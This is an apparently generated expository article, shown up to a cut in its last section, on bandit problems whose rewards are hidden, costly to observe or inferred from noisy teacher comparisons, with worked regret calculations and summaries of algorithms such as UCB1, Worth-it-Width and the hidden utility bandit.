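# Bandit problems with hidden utilities and unreliable information sources

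## The standard bandit problem and what changes when rewards are hidden

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose payoffs the chooser does not know in advance. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits" in American slang) that look identical but pay at different rates. Thompson described the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind. A doctor has several treatments for one disease, and each patient provides evidence only about the treatment they receive. Researchers have since applied the model to advertising, pricing, network routing and programs that play Go.

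In the standard bandit problem, the learner sees the outcome of each choice, but in practice the outcome often can't be observed. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a COVID-19 vaccine trial, where many infections cause no symptoms and the available tests differ in accuracy and price. Companies that train language models on human preferences face the same difficulty, because they record only which of two answers an annotator picked, and annotators disagree with one another. Bandit models with hidden rewards cover such cases. The learner still tries to maximize its total reward, but it has to infer the rewards from other information.

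### Regret and upper confidence bounds

In the basic stochastic model described in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), a learner pulls one of K arms in each of T rounds, where T is the horizon. Each pull yields a reward between 0 and 1, drawn at random from that arm's fixed distribution. The learner knows K and T but not the distributions, and it observes only the reward of the arm it pulls.

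Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a and μ* for the highest mean. The gap of arm a is Δ(a) = μ* − μ(a). If a_t is the arm that the learner pulls in round t, its regret is

R(T) = T·μ* − Σ μ(a_t).

Grouping the rounds by arm turns this into Σ Δ(a)·n(a), where n(a) is the number of times the learner pulled arm a. This form is usually easier to use because it reduces the problem to counting pulls of bad arms. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) calls the expected value of this quantity pseudo-regret, since it compares mean rewards and ignores luck. Measuring regret against the arm with the highest total reward in hindsight would in general add a term of order √T from random fluctuation alone.

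A learner that always pulls the arm with the best average so far can abandon the better arm after a few unlucky draws and never return to it. Sampling every arm evenly avoids this but wastes most of the rounds. This is the tension between exploration (pulling an arm to learn about it) and exploitation (pulling the arm that looks best now). A simple compromise is to explore first and then exploit, but regret then grows as T^(2/3), which is faster than necessary.

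UCB1, an algorithm that Auer and colleagues published in 2002, repeatedly computes a score for each arm and pulls the arm with the highest score, so it has no separate exploration and exploitation phases. The score, called the upper confidence bound, is the arm's average reward so far plus a confidence radius √(2 ln T / n), where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled. The radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its mean. With this radius, the probability that an arm's true mean lies more than one radius from its average is at most 2/T⁴. An arm can have the highest score because its average reward is high or because the learner has pulled it only a few times.

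Suppose arm A has a true mean of 0.7, arm B has a true mean of 0.4, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. After 980 rounds, the learner has pulled A 900 times with an average of 0.70, and B 80 times with an average of 0.40. A's radius is 0.143, so its score is 0.843. B's radius is 0.480, so its score is 0.880, and UCB1 pulls B despite its much lower average. If B's average stays at 0.40, fourteen more pulls shrink its radius enough to bring its score just below A's, and the learner goes back to A.

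Suppose both true means lie inside their confidence intervals. Whenever UCB1 pulls B, B's score is at least A's score, which is at least A's true mean of 0.7. B's score also exceeds B's true mean by at most two radii, so UCB1 can pull B only while two radii cover the gap of 0.3. They stop covering it after 8 ln T / Δ² pulls of B, about 819 here. This limits the regret to roughly 246, compared with 3,000 for a learner that always pulls B. The bound is loose. If both observed averages equalled their true means, B would get about 156 pulls in the whole run and the regret would be about 47.

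The first benchmark is regret on a fixed instance, where each inferior arm adds regret of order log T / Δ, the number of pulls times the gap. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that regret must grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that does tolerably well on every instance. The second benchmark is minimax regret, the best algorithm's regret on its worst instance, which is of order √(KT). UCB1 comes within a logarithmic factor of that, and Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe a modification, MOSS, that removes the factor.

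The two rates are compatible. Although log T / Δ goes to infinity as the gap Δ shrinks, the regret from an arm with that gap can never exceed TΔ, even if the learner pulls nothing else. With a gap of 0.001 and 10,000 rounds, the worst possible regret is 10. Finding out which arm is better would take on the order of 1/Δ², or a million, pulls, so the learner will probably never know, but the choice hardly affects the regret. The bounds allow the most regret at intermediate gaps. In the two-arm example, the upper bounds TΔ and 8 ln T / Δ cross at a gap of about 0.09, where each allows regret of about 860. Balancing the bounds in the same way for K arms gives a rate of √(KT log T).

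These results depend on each pull providing both a reward and data about the arm. While the learner cannot tell two nearly equal arms apart, it pulls one of them, so it earns almost the best available reward as it collects data. If collecting data is a separate action with its own penalty, the learner incurs that penalty in full to tell the arms apart, however small the difference between them, and in some models the worst-case regret rate rises to T^(2/3).

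### When the reward and the signal come apart

Partial monitoring, which goes back to Rustichini (1999), is the general theory of problems in which the learner's loss is separate from the feedback it sees. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) studies finite games defined by two tables, one of losses and one of signals, each with a row for every action and a column for every possible outcome. The learner picks a row, the environment picks a column, and the learner suffers the corresponding loss but sees only the corresponding signal. An ordinary bandit is the special case in which the signal is the loss. Signals can also be less informative, such as feedback, mentioned by Slivkins, that reveals only whether the reward was above zero.

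Finite games of this kind fall into four classes by minimax regret, which is either zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) gives the intuition that regret stays near √T if the learner can get information from actions that are only slightly bad, and grows faster if the informative actions are very bad. The four classes don't cover games with infinitely many outcomes, where every exponent between 1/2 and 1 occurs in some game, according to *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring* (2022).

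Linear regret, the last class, arises when no signal separates the actions that matter. Suppose the mean rewards are either (0.7, 0.4) or (0.4, 0.7), and the signals have the same distribution in both cases. Any learner then behaves the same way in both, and each pull is wrong in exactly one of them. The two regrets therefore add up to 0.3T, so in at least one case the learner loses 0.15T or more. The best arm is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited observations would not determine it. No algorithm can get around this, so it makes sense to check identifiability before looking at a regret bound.

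Most hidden-reward models give the learner some signal about rewards but impair it. The learner may have to spend money or rounds to get the signal. In the hidden utility bandit of Freedman and colleagues, for instance, each round the learner either pulls an arm, whose utility it receives but doesn't see, or pays a teacher to compare two items. Other models replace numbers with comparisons. In a dueling bandit, the learner pulls two arms and finds out only which did better. The original motivation was web search, where a numerical score for a page of results is a crude guess at user satisfaction, but experimenters can tell fairly reliably which of two pages users prefer.

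Even a free numerical report can be wrong, and the kind of error matters more than its size. Noise is error that averages out over repeated reports. *One Good Source is All You Need* (Anand, Luo and Saha, 2026) studies sources whose only error is noise. Each report is the arm's true mean plus a random error with mean zero, and the sources differ only in the spread of that error. The average of n reports has a standard error of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single report, so even a very noisy source becomes precise with enough reports. A source with σ = 0.5 needs 25 times as many reports as one with σ = 0.1 to reach the same precision.

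Bias is error that does not average out. Suppose two arms have mean rewards of 0.7 and 0.6, and a source always overstates the second by 0.2. The average reports converge to 0.7 and 0.8, so the learner settles on the worse arm and loses an average of 0.1 per round from then on. More reports only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value. If the source overstated both arms by 0.2, the errors would cancel in the comparison and the choice would be unaffected. Bias can therefore mislead the learner about which arm is better only when it differs between arms, and this difference may be impossible to detect from the reports alone.

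Corruption is deliberate or accidental tampering with some of the reports. Models of it usually include a corruption budget, an upper limit on the total distortion over all rounds. As reports accumulate, a fixed budget shifts their average less, so accurate reports can eventually outweigh the corrupted ones, whereas a constant bias does not shrink with more data. Corruption is easy to confuse with the adversarial bandit, which Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi introduce as a rigged casino whose owner sets every payout as he likes. In that problem the gambler sees and keeps the actual payout, and a randomised algorithm called Exp3 still holds pseudo-regret to about √(KT ln K). Under corruption, the learner is judged on the true reward but sees a report that may have been altered.

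Finally, the source may not yet know the answer. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) considers a robot that sees which arms a person asks for, while only the person, who is still learning, sees the rewards. Someone who gave up on a good arm after one bad draw may never ask for it again, so one mistake can lead to more. It is therefore statistically wrong to treat these mistakes as random noise around a settled preference.

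### What comparisons can and cannot determine

To learn from comparisons one needs a model of how the answers depend on the utilities. The usual choice in reward learning is the Boltzmann model. A teacher who compares items i and j, with true utilities U(i) and U(j), prefers i with probability

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j)))).

The parameter β ≥ 0 is the teacher's rationality. At β = 0 the teacher answers at random, and as β grows the probability of an error approaches zero. Freedman and colleagues give the example of professors who judge which kinds of paper are relevant to a PhD student. Application papers have utility 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1, and the three professors have β of 0, 0.01 and 50. The table gives the probability of a correct answer for each pair of paper types, with a row for β = 1 added to show the middle of the range.

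| β | 8 against 5 | 5 against 1 | 8 against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.01 | 0.507 | 0.510 | 0.517 |
| 1 | 0.953 | 0.982 | 0.999 |
| 50 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Accuracy rises from left to right because the utility gap grows. People make more mistakes when options have similar utilities, and Freedman and colleagues think the model probably succeeds because it captures this pattern, though they acknowledge that it leaves out much about how humans decide.

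The formula also runs backwards. If p is the long-run frequency with which a teacher prefers i to j, then

U(i) − U(j) = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p)).

If a teacher with β = 1 picks application papers over benchmark papers 95.3% of the time, the two utilities differ by 3. Comparisons identify utilities only up to an added constant, so utilities of 108, 105 and 101 would produce the same answers as 8, 5 and 1. If β is also unknown, comparisons can't identify even the size of the difference, because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. For example, utilities of 16, 10 and 2 with β = 0.5 give the same probabilities as those in the β = 1 row.

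This ambiguity doesn't affect the choice among arms, because adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by the same positive number, doesn't change which arm is best. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) sets out the corresponding result for sequences of actions, which is that Boltzmann comparisons determine the total reward of each sequence up to a constant, and therefore the optimal policy, as long as the person comparing the sequences sees everything that happened in them. The ambiguity matters when the learner has to weigh utility against something else. Whether a query that costs 1 is worth making depends on whether the utilities at stake differ by 0.3 or by 30, so the learner needs to know the scale. If a query also uses up a round in which the learner could have pulled an arm, the constant matters too, because it is part of the utility the learner gives up.

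A teacher who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Without errors, comparisons give only an order (8 beats 5, 5 beats 1), whereas the error rate also reveals the distances. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes this point in general form. However, identifiability assumes unlimited data, and the professor example shows that it can be of little use in practice. At β = 50, the chance of a wrong answer on the closest pair is about 7 in 10⁶⁶, so nobody will ever see the errors needed to estimate the distances. At β = 0.01, errors are plentiful, but it takes nearly 18,000 answers before the preference for 8 over 5 is two standard errors from a coin flip.

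### Three measures of success

Papers on hidden rewards don't all measure the same thing, so their results are hard to compare. Regret includes the loss from every suboptimal pull, plus query costs if the model has them. A standard regret bound holds for every instance the model allows, including the hardest.

Sample complexity is the number of observations or queries a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence. It ignores the rewards collected along the way, so it suits a laboratory or simulator, where poor trials do no harm. When the best of K arms leads by a margin of order ε, identifying it reliably takes on the order of K/ε² pulls. Near-ties therefore need the most pulls, even though choosing the wrong arm adds little regret. Distinguishing the two arms with a gap of 0.001 takes something like a million pulls.

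Freedman and colleagues use a third measure, expected discounted reward. The learner starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible utilities and arms, and a reward t rounds ahead is multiplied by γ^t, with γ somewhat below 1. They argue that the usual comparison with an oracle that always pulls the best arm does not suit their problem, because the oracle never needs to ask and the comparison therefore leaves out the value and cost of asking. They compare against the Bayes-optimal policy, which earns the most on average given the same prior and asks when the answer is worth its cost. The weakness of the approach is its reliance on the prior, which, as Slivkins notes, the algorithm may not fully know.

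A Bayes-optimal learner may also choose not to find out which arm is best. With γ = 0.99, the weights on all future rounds add up to 100, so if two arms differ by 0.01, learning which is better can add at most 1 to the total discounted reward. If pulls reveal nothing and the only available query subtracts 2 from that total, the optimal policy never queries. It always pulls the arm with the higher expected reward under its prior, and if that arm is actually the worse one, its undiscounted regret grows linearly.

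## Paying to observe the reward

The simplest way to hide the reward is to charge the learner to see it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues call this model the active multi-armed bandit in *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), and they first presented it at a workshop in 2016. In each round the learner pulls one of K arms and chooses whether to pay a fixed fee c, the query cost, to see the resulting reward. The learner receives the reward either way. In a clinical trial, for example, a patient benefits from a good treatment even if nobody pays for a test to measure the benefit. The fee reveals the true reward of the current pull, whereas in the hidden utility bandit the learner pays for a teacher's comparison of two items.

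If r_t is the reward in round t, and q_t is 1 when the learner pays and 0 when it doesn't, the regret is

R(T) = E[Σ (μ* − r_t + c·q_t)].

Regret is measured against a player who always pulls the best arm and never pays. A learner that pays in every round loses cT in fees, and one that never pays has no evidence about which arm to pull, so both have linear regret. To avoid this, the learner has to pay in some rounds and then stop.

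The learner can do all its paying at the start. After a round without a query, it has the same information as before and fewer rounds in which to use it, so a query that wasn't worth the fee then is worth even less now. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026) prove in *The Price of Knowledge* that any policy can be converted into one that pays only at the start and does no worse on any instance. The new policy simulates a copy of the original and carries out the copy's paid rounds first. It then picks one of the copy's unpaid pulls at random and repeats that arm until the end. Unpaid pulls reveal nothing, so postponing them doesn't affect what the learner finds out, and the randomly chosen pull has the same expected regret per round as the average over all the unpaid pulls.

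### The T^(2/3) rate

Suppose the learner pulls each arm m times, pays for every reward, and then commits to the arm with the highest average. The fees come to cKm. An average of m rewards is off by an amount of order 1/√m, so the chosen arm may be worse than the best one by about that much, which costs up to about T/√m over the horizon. More queries raise the first cost and lower the second. The two are equal when

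m = (T / cK)^(2/3),

and each of them is then (cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

With two arms, a fee of 1 and a horizon of 10,000, m is about 292 and the total is about 1,170. The exact minimum is about 1,105, at m = 184. The standard bandit's rate, √(KT), gives about 141. These figures leave out constants, logarithms and the reward lost while the learner samples bad arms. That loss is at most 1 per pull, so with a fee of 1 it can at most double the first phase's total. If c is below √(K/T), which is 0.014 here, the learner can run an ordinary bandit algorithm and pay every time, because the fees then add up to less than √(KT).

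A better schedule of queries would not improve the rate. Telling apart two arms with a gap of Δ still takes on the order of 1/Δ² observations, but each now costs c however small the gap is, so the loss from finding the better arm is about c/Δ² instead of 1/Δ. This equals the loss from a wrong guess, TΔ, when Δ = (c/T)^(1/3). Here that gap is about 0.046, and both losses are about 464, compared with about 100 at the worst gap in the standard bandit.

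Tucker, Biddulph and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits with Costly Reward Observations*, use this to prove that every algorithm has worst-case regret of order c^(1/3)·T^(2/3) or more. They hide one slightly biased coin, which gives a reward of 1 with probability (1 + ε)/2, among K − 1 fair ones. After n paid observations, the probability of any event differs by at most ε√n from what it would be if all the coins were fair. With ε = (c/T)^(1/3), a learner that buys few observations will often miss the biased coin, and one that buys enough to find it pays fees comparable to the regret from missing it. The constants in their proof give a positive bound only for more than six arms, but Schur and colleagues prove a lower bound of order (cK)^(1/3)·T^(2/3), up to logarithms, which holds for two or more arms and grows with K.

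On an instance with a fixed gap, regret still grows only logarithmically. *Query-Reward Tradeoffs in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) presents an algorithm that adapts to the instance and queries in only O(log T) rounds. But the fee changes how regret depends on the gap. For Gaussian rewards with variance σ², Schur and colleagues show that the regret of any algorithm that performs reasonably well on every instance is eventually at least 2σ²·log T times a sum over the arms. With a fee of c, each inferior arm with gap Δ contributes (Δ + c)/Δ² to the sum. The best arm contributes c/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap, because the learner has to pay to observe that arm too. Without a fee, the sum includes only 1/Δ for each inferior arm. For two arms with a gap of 0.3 and a fee of 1, the sum is 25.6 instead of 3.3, nearly eight times as large. With a gap of 0.03, it is about 68 times as large.

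### The four classes of partial monitoring games

Partial monitoring theory gives another explanation of the exponent 2/3. If each reward is 0 or 1, the active bandit is a finite partial monitoring game with 2K actions, since each of the K arms can be played with or without a query. The signal is the reward if the learner queries and a blank otherwise.

The class of a game depends on how the learner can compare two actions that can tie for best. To tell which is better when the tie is slightly broken, the learner has to estimate the difference between their losses. The game is locally observable if, for every such pair, the learner can estimate this difference using only actions that are optimal whenever the two tie for best. It is globally observable if, for every such pair, the learner can estimate the difference using some combination of actions, however bad.

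| Class | Minimax regret | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | One action is best whatever happens | A bandit with one arm |
| Easy | √T | Locally observable | The standard bandit |
| Hard | T^(2/3) | Globally but not locally observable | The active bandit with c > 0 |
| Hopeless | T | Not globally observable | Hidden rewards and no queries |

In the active bandit, two arms pulled without a query can tie for best. Near the tie, only these two actions are close to optimal, and neither reveals a reward. Pulling an arm with a query reveals its reward but earns c less, so it is never optimal when c > 0. The game is therefore not locally observable, but it is globally observable because the learner can query any arm. When c = 0, querying loses nothing, so the informative actions are also optimal at the tie and the game is in the easy class.

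The classification concerns only how regret grows with T. Krueger and colleagues point out that algorithms designed for the optimal rate in T can treat the fee as a constant and ignore its size. In practice it matters a great deal whether an observation costs 2 or 50, so they looked for a rule that takes the fee into account.

### Deciding when to stop paying

The usual exploration methods do not help the learner decide whether to query. An optimistic algorithm such as UCB1 takes the action with the highest plausible payoff. Thompson sampling draws one possible set of mean rewards from the learner's beliefs and takes the action that would be best if the draw were correct. But pulling an arm with a query yields exactly c less than pulling the same arm without one, whatever the mean rewards are, so neither method would ever query.

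A more promising rule is to pay whenever the expected benefit of one more observation exceeds the fee, but it usually stops too early because one observation rarely changes which arm looks best. Suppose arm A has succeeded 7 times out of 10 and arm B 4 times out of 10. With a uniform prior, their posterior means are 0.667 and 0.417. One more success would raise B's mean only to 0.462, and one more failure would lower A's only to 0.615. No single observation can change the choice, so the value of observing once more is exactly zero and the learner stops paying, even if the fee is tiny. Yet B has about a 10% chance of being the better arm, and committing to A for another 10,000 rounds has an expected regret of about 94.

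The learner therefore has to value whole sequences of queries. For arms with 0 or 1 rewards, dynamic programming finds the exact Bayes-optimal policy, but the number of belief states is of order T^(2K), or about 10^16 for two arms and 10,000 rounds. The learner also can't simplify the problem by scoring each arm separately, as UCB1 does, because the best choice between two arms can depend on what the learner believes about a third. Krueger and colleagues propose an approximation, the mind-changing cost heuristic, which works as follows in each round.

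1. Estimate m̂, the number of consecutive queries it would take to bring the second-best arm's posterior mean level with the leader's. The formula is 2·((n + 1)·Δ̂)², rounded up, where n is the number of observations of an arm and Δ̂ is its estimated distance behind the leader. The heuristic uses the arm for which this number is smallest.
2. Calculate the expected regret, under current beliefs, of committing to the leader for all remaining rounds.
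3. If c·m̂ is less than α times that regret, pay for an observation and let a standard bandit algorithm choose the arm. The constant α is a tuning parameter.
4. Otherwise commit to the leader and never pay again.

The square in the formula fits a random walk, which typically needs a number of steps proportional to the square of the distance it has to cover. In the example above, n is 10 and Δ̂ is 0.25, so m̂ is 16. With α = 1 and a fee of 1, the heuristic pays because 16 is less than 94. It would stop paying at a fee of 6, since 96 is more than 94.

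Krueger and colleagues tested the heuristic in simulations with 10,000 rounds and fees of 2 and 50. They compared it with three other rules. The first, a knowledge gradient, uses Gaussian approximations to estimate the value of several queries at once. The second queries with probability 1/t in round t. The third queries until the underlying bandit algorithm settles on one arm. The heuristic never quite beat the best of these, but it was more robust to changes in the fee. The second and third rules sometimes did badly because they ignore the fee. In a six-armed test with a fee of 2, the heuristic had slightly lower average regret than a well-chosen fixed stopping time, and the choice of α mattered much less than the choice of stopping time. The experiments were small, and the paper proves no regret bound for the heuristic.

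### Algorithms with regret guarantees

Tucker and colleagues provide the missing guarantees. Their simplest method, Fixed-N, adapts an ordinary bandit algorithm whose regret after n rounds is at most B√n, and pays to observe the reward only in those n rounds. If the average regret per round is no worse after the learner stops paying than before, total regret is at most cn + TB/√n. Setting n = (TB/2c)^(2/3) minimizes this bound, which is then of order c^(1/3)·B^(2/3)·T^(2/3). The learner can meet the condition by picking one of its first n pulls at random and playing that arm in every remaining round.

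The original paper writes K for the constant B, which may have caused a misunderstanding. Schur and colleagues report that their bound grows as the number of arms to the power 1/3, compared with 2/3 for earlier work. But for upper-confidence-bound algorithms, B grows roughly as the square root of the number of arms, so the Fixed-N bound also grows as the number of arms to the power 1/3.

Fixed-N chooses the number of queries before seeing any data, so it pays as much on an easy instance as on a hard one. Worth-it-Width, the second method of Tucker and colleagues, keeps a confidence interval for each arm and stops paying in either of two cases: when the intervals show which arm is best, or when they show that no arm can beat the current choice by more than

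w = (8c·log(2KT/δ) / T)^(1/3),

where δ is the allowed probability of error. Below that width, a wrong choice costs less than finding out. With two arms, a fee of 1, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, w is about 0.22, well above the 0.046 of the rough calculation, because the guarantee needs wide intervals. The proven regret is of order K·c^(1/3)·T^(2/3) up to logarithms, so its dependence on K is worse than that of Fixed-N.

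In a third method, Delta Max Regret, the agent pays when one more observation would reduce an upper bound on future regret by more than c. This avoids the problem with the one-step value of information, since an observation always narrows a confidence interval even if it doesn't change the leading arm.

Tucker and colleagues compared the methods on two arms with a fee of 1, various gaps, and horizons from 1,000 to 100,000. Delta Max Regret did at least as well as Worth-it-Width throughout and much better at small gaps. Its results against the mind-changing cost heuristic were mixed. The heuristic committed to an arm earlier but was much more likely to choose the wrong one. These mistakes did little harm with small gaps and short horizons, and more harm otherwise.

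Another of their tests shows that the learner also has to choose arms differently while it is paying. They ran UCB and paid until one arm's lower confidence bound exceeded every other arm's upper bound. This did about as badly as paying forever, because UCB mostly pulls the arm that looks best so far and doesn't observe the others often enough to rule them out. Paying for the less-observed of the two leading candidates solved the problem when the gap between them was large, but the width w was still necessary when the gap was small.

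When the fee varies between arms, Schur and colleagues show that the worst-case rate depends on the sum of the fees and is (Σc)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) up to logarithms. For example, if ten arms have a fee of 0.1 and one has a fee of 10, the fees sum to 11. A method that assumes the highest fee for every arm would use a sum of 110, which makes its bound about 2.2 times as large. Further savings are possible when arms are similar, because the learner can estimate an expensive arm from observations of cheap ones like it. In simulations where the expensive arms resembled cheap ones, the regret of their algorithm C3-GP hardly changed as the highest fee rose, while that of Fixed-N and Worth-it-Width increased. However, some of the difference arises because those two methods assume equal fees and were run with the highest fee for every arm.

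Querying first and then stopping is no longer enough when the learner sees a context, which is information about the current round, before acting. For example, a content moderation system might need a human label for an unusual message after handling a thousand ordinary ones without help. Tucker and colleagues tested Delta Max Regret on records of clicks on articles on Yahoo's front page. After paying for its labels, it did as well as a regression model that had seen all the data for free. Fixed-N did poorly because it bought more labels than it needed.

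### When rewards may be adversarial

All the guarantees so far assume that each arm's reward distribution stays the same. If an adversary can choose the rewards, a learner that stops paying is defenceless, because the arm it has committed to can turn bad without its noticing. Seldin, Bartlett and colleagues (2014), in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations*, allow for this. Their learner can also observe arms that it doesn't pull, as many as it likes in each round, at a fee of c each. They give an algorithm with regret

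O((cK ln K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T ln K))

and a lower bound that matches it up to logarithms. As the fee goes to zero, only the second term remains. It is smaller than the standard bandit's √(KT) because a learner with free observations sees every arm in every round.

That algorithm's guarantee covers the worst case, but the rewards may be random and easy to learn. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) gives one algorithm that handles both cases without being told which one applies. It works with losses instead of rewards and keeps a probability for pulling each arm. It observes each arm independently with a small probability r and divides any observed loss by r, which makes the estimate correct on average. Observing less often costs less but makes the estimates more variable.

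If β controls how slowly the pulling probabilities change and γ = cKr is the expected fee per round, the regret has three parts: roughly T/(βγ) from noisy estimates, β from slow adaptation and Tγ from fees. These are equal when γ = T^(−1/3) and β = T^(2/3), which again gives regret of order T^(2/3). The algorithm adjusts β and γ as it runs. When the losses are random, the pulling probabilities concentrate on the best arm, the noise term shrinks, and the algorithm observes less and less often, so its regret grows only logarithmically.

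*Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) extends the approach to contexts described by d numbers, where each arm's expected loss is a linear function of the context. It gives two algorithms, Agg-SPB and CE-SPB. The table omits numerical constants from the bounds, as well as all terms that don't grow with T except the last term of CE-SPB. Δ is the smallest gap.

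| Algorithm | Adversarial losses | Random losses |
|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya and Ito, no contexts | (cK log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √(T log K) | max(c, 1)·K log K·log(TΔ³) / Δ² |
| Agg-SPB | (cKd log K)^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √((cKB + d)·T log K) | ρ·log(TΔ³) / Δ² |
| CE-SPB | (cKd log T)^(1/3)·(T log K)^(2/3) + √(K(d + cB)·T log T log K) + B log K | K(d + cB)·log²T / Δ + cKd·log³T / Δ² + B log K |

B measures how unevenly the contexts cover the d dimensions. In the Agg-SPB bound, ρ is log K times the larger of cKd/μ² and (cKB + d)/μ, where μ is the probability of the rarest context.

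With adversarial losses, both contextual algorithms match the best possible growth in c, K, d and T up to logarithmic factors. With random losses, Baudry and colleagues show that on some instances the fees alone must be of order cKd·log T/Δ², and both algorithms exceed this. Agg-SPB uses one observation probability for all arms and contexts, and its bound worsens if any context is rare. Even with d equally likely contexts, its bound is too large by a factor of about d² log K. CE-SPB sets a separate probability for each arm and context, which removes the dependence on μ but adds a factor of log²T. With ten equally likely contexts and 10,000 rounds, the extra factor is about 100 log K for Agg-SPB and 85 for CE-SPB. Both guarantees also require the learner to know the exact distribution of contexts in advance. Whether one algorithm can achieve Agg-SPB's log T growth without its dependence on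 rare contexts is an open question.

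## The hidden utility bandit and what teachers' answers reveal

In the active bandit, the learner can pay a fee to see the true reward of one pull. Often nobody can supply that reward value, and the learner has to rely on opinions about which outcomes are better. *Active Teacher Selection for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023; revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) introduced the hidden utility bandit for this case. Each pull produces an item, such as a research paper or a patient's symptoms. The learner sees the item but not its utility.

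### The model and an example

The definition has seven elements. The last column of the table gives their values in the example of the PhD student and the three professors, where the learner is a system that recommends conferences to the student.

| Element | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| I | The N items | Application, benchmark and theory papers |
| U | The hidden utility of each item, between limits u_min and u_max | 8, 5 and 1 |
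| C | The K arms, each with a fixed probability distribution over items | The conferences ICLR, ICML and AAAI |
| β | The rationality parameter of each teacher | 0, 0.01 and 50 |
| F | The cost of asking each teacher | 0 for all three professors |
| Q | The query profile, which gives the probability that a query concerns each pair of items | Pairs chosen at random |
| γ | The discount factor | 0.99 in the simulations |

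The learner knows all of this except the utilities and the arms' distributions. In each round it either pulls an arm or asks a teacher. If it pulls an arm, it sees an item drawn from that arm's distribution and receives the item's utility. If it asks a teacher, it sees a pair of items drawn from Q, hears which one the teacher prefers, and incurs the teacher's query cost. It can choose the teacher but not the pair. The teacher's answer follows the Boltzmann formula with that teacher's β. The learner tries to maximize the expected discounted sum of utilities, net of query costs. (The formal definition adds costs to this sum, so they must be negative there, while the version used for planning subtracts them.) Even a query with a cost of 0 uses up a round, so the student reads no paper that day.

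The hidden utility bandit rests on the strong assumption that all teachers share one utility function, so any disagreement between them is error. Freedman and colleagues note that annotators and researchers in three language-model projects disagreed 23% to 37% of the time, and some of that disagreement presumably reflects different values. They leave combining different values to social choice theory.

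In a hidden utility bandit, the learner finds out which items each arm produces by pulling it, but can learn the items' utilities only from teachers. If the learner already knew the utilities, seeing an item would be the same as seeing a reward, and the model would reduce to an ordinary bandit.

In the example, the conferences publish the three kinds of paper in different proportions.

| Conference | Application | Benchmark | Theory | Expected utility |
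|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 6.6 |
| ICML | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5.6 |
| AAAI | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3.2 |

Suppose the learner has worked out these proportions and knows that application papers are better than benchmark papers, which are better than theory papers. It can rule out AAAI, because ICML has the same share of application papers and has benchmark papers in place of AAAI's theory papers. But it can't choose between ICLR and ICML, because ICLR has more application papers but also more theory papers.

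If the utilities of benchmark and theory papers stay fixed at 5 and 1, and application papers have utility a, then ICLR is worth 0.8a + 0.2 and ICML is worth 0.2a + 4. They are equal when a is about 6.33. At a = 8, ICLR is worth more, 6.6 to 5.6. At a = 6, ICML is worth more, 5.2 to 5.0. The three kinds of paper rank in the same order in both cases, so their order alone cannot determine the best arm.

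For any utilities, ICLR's lead over ICML is

0.6·(U(A) − U(B)) − 0.2·(U(B) − U(T)),

where A, B and T stand for application, benchmark and theory papers. ICLR is the better choice exactly when the gap between application and benchmark papers is more than a third of the gap between benchmark and theory papers. With the true utilities the gaps are 3 and 4, so it clears the threshold easily. The learner needs only the ratio of the two gaps, not their absolute size.

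This difficulty arises only when there are at least three items. With two, the best arm is the one most likely to produce the better item. Freedman and colleagues illustrate the two-item case with two vending machines that dispense apples, worth 8, and bananas, worth 2. The learner tries each machine once, asks an expert taster which fruit is better, and uses the apple machine from then on.

The same problem arises in other forms of reward learning. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the example of a risky action that has equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. Error-free comparisons between outcomes show that winning is better than losing, but not how much better, which determines whether the gamble is worth taking.

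The learner's problem is hard partly because teachers in the hidden utility bandit compare only single items, so the learner has to infer the sizes of the utility gaps from the teachers' mistakes. If it could instead ask a professor to compare a random ICLR paper with a random ICML paper, as two gambles, a professor who made no mistakes could identify the better conference in one answer.

### Naive inference

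The simplest approach is to gather data for a fixed time and then commit to an arm. Freedman and colleagues call this naive inference and use it as a baseline because it resembles the usual way of training language models on human preferences, in which developers collect a batch of comparisons, fit a reward model to it, and then optimize against that model. Naive inference has five steps.

1. For T rounds, toss a fair coin. On heads, pull a random arm and record the item. On tails, ask for a comparison and record the answer.
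2. Estimate each arm's distribution from the share of each item among its pulls.
3. For one chosen teacher, take the observed frequency P̂ with which the teacher preferred i to j, and run the Boltzmann formula backwards to estimate the gap between them.
4. Find the pair with the largest estimated gap. Give the worse item of that pair the utility u_min, and place every other item above it according to its estimated gap.
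5. Pull the arm with the highest estimated expected utility in every remaining round.

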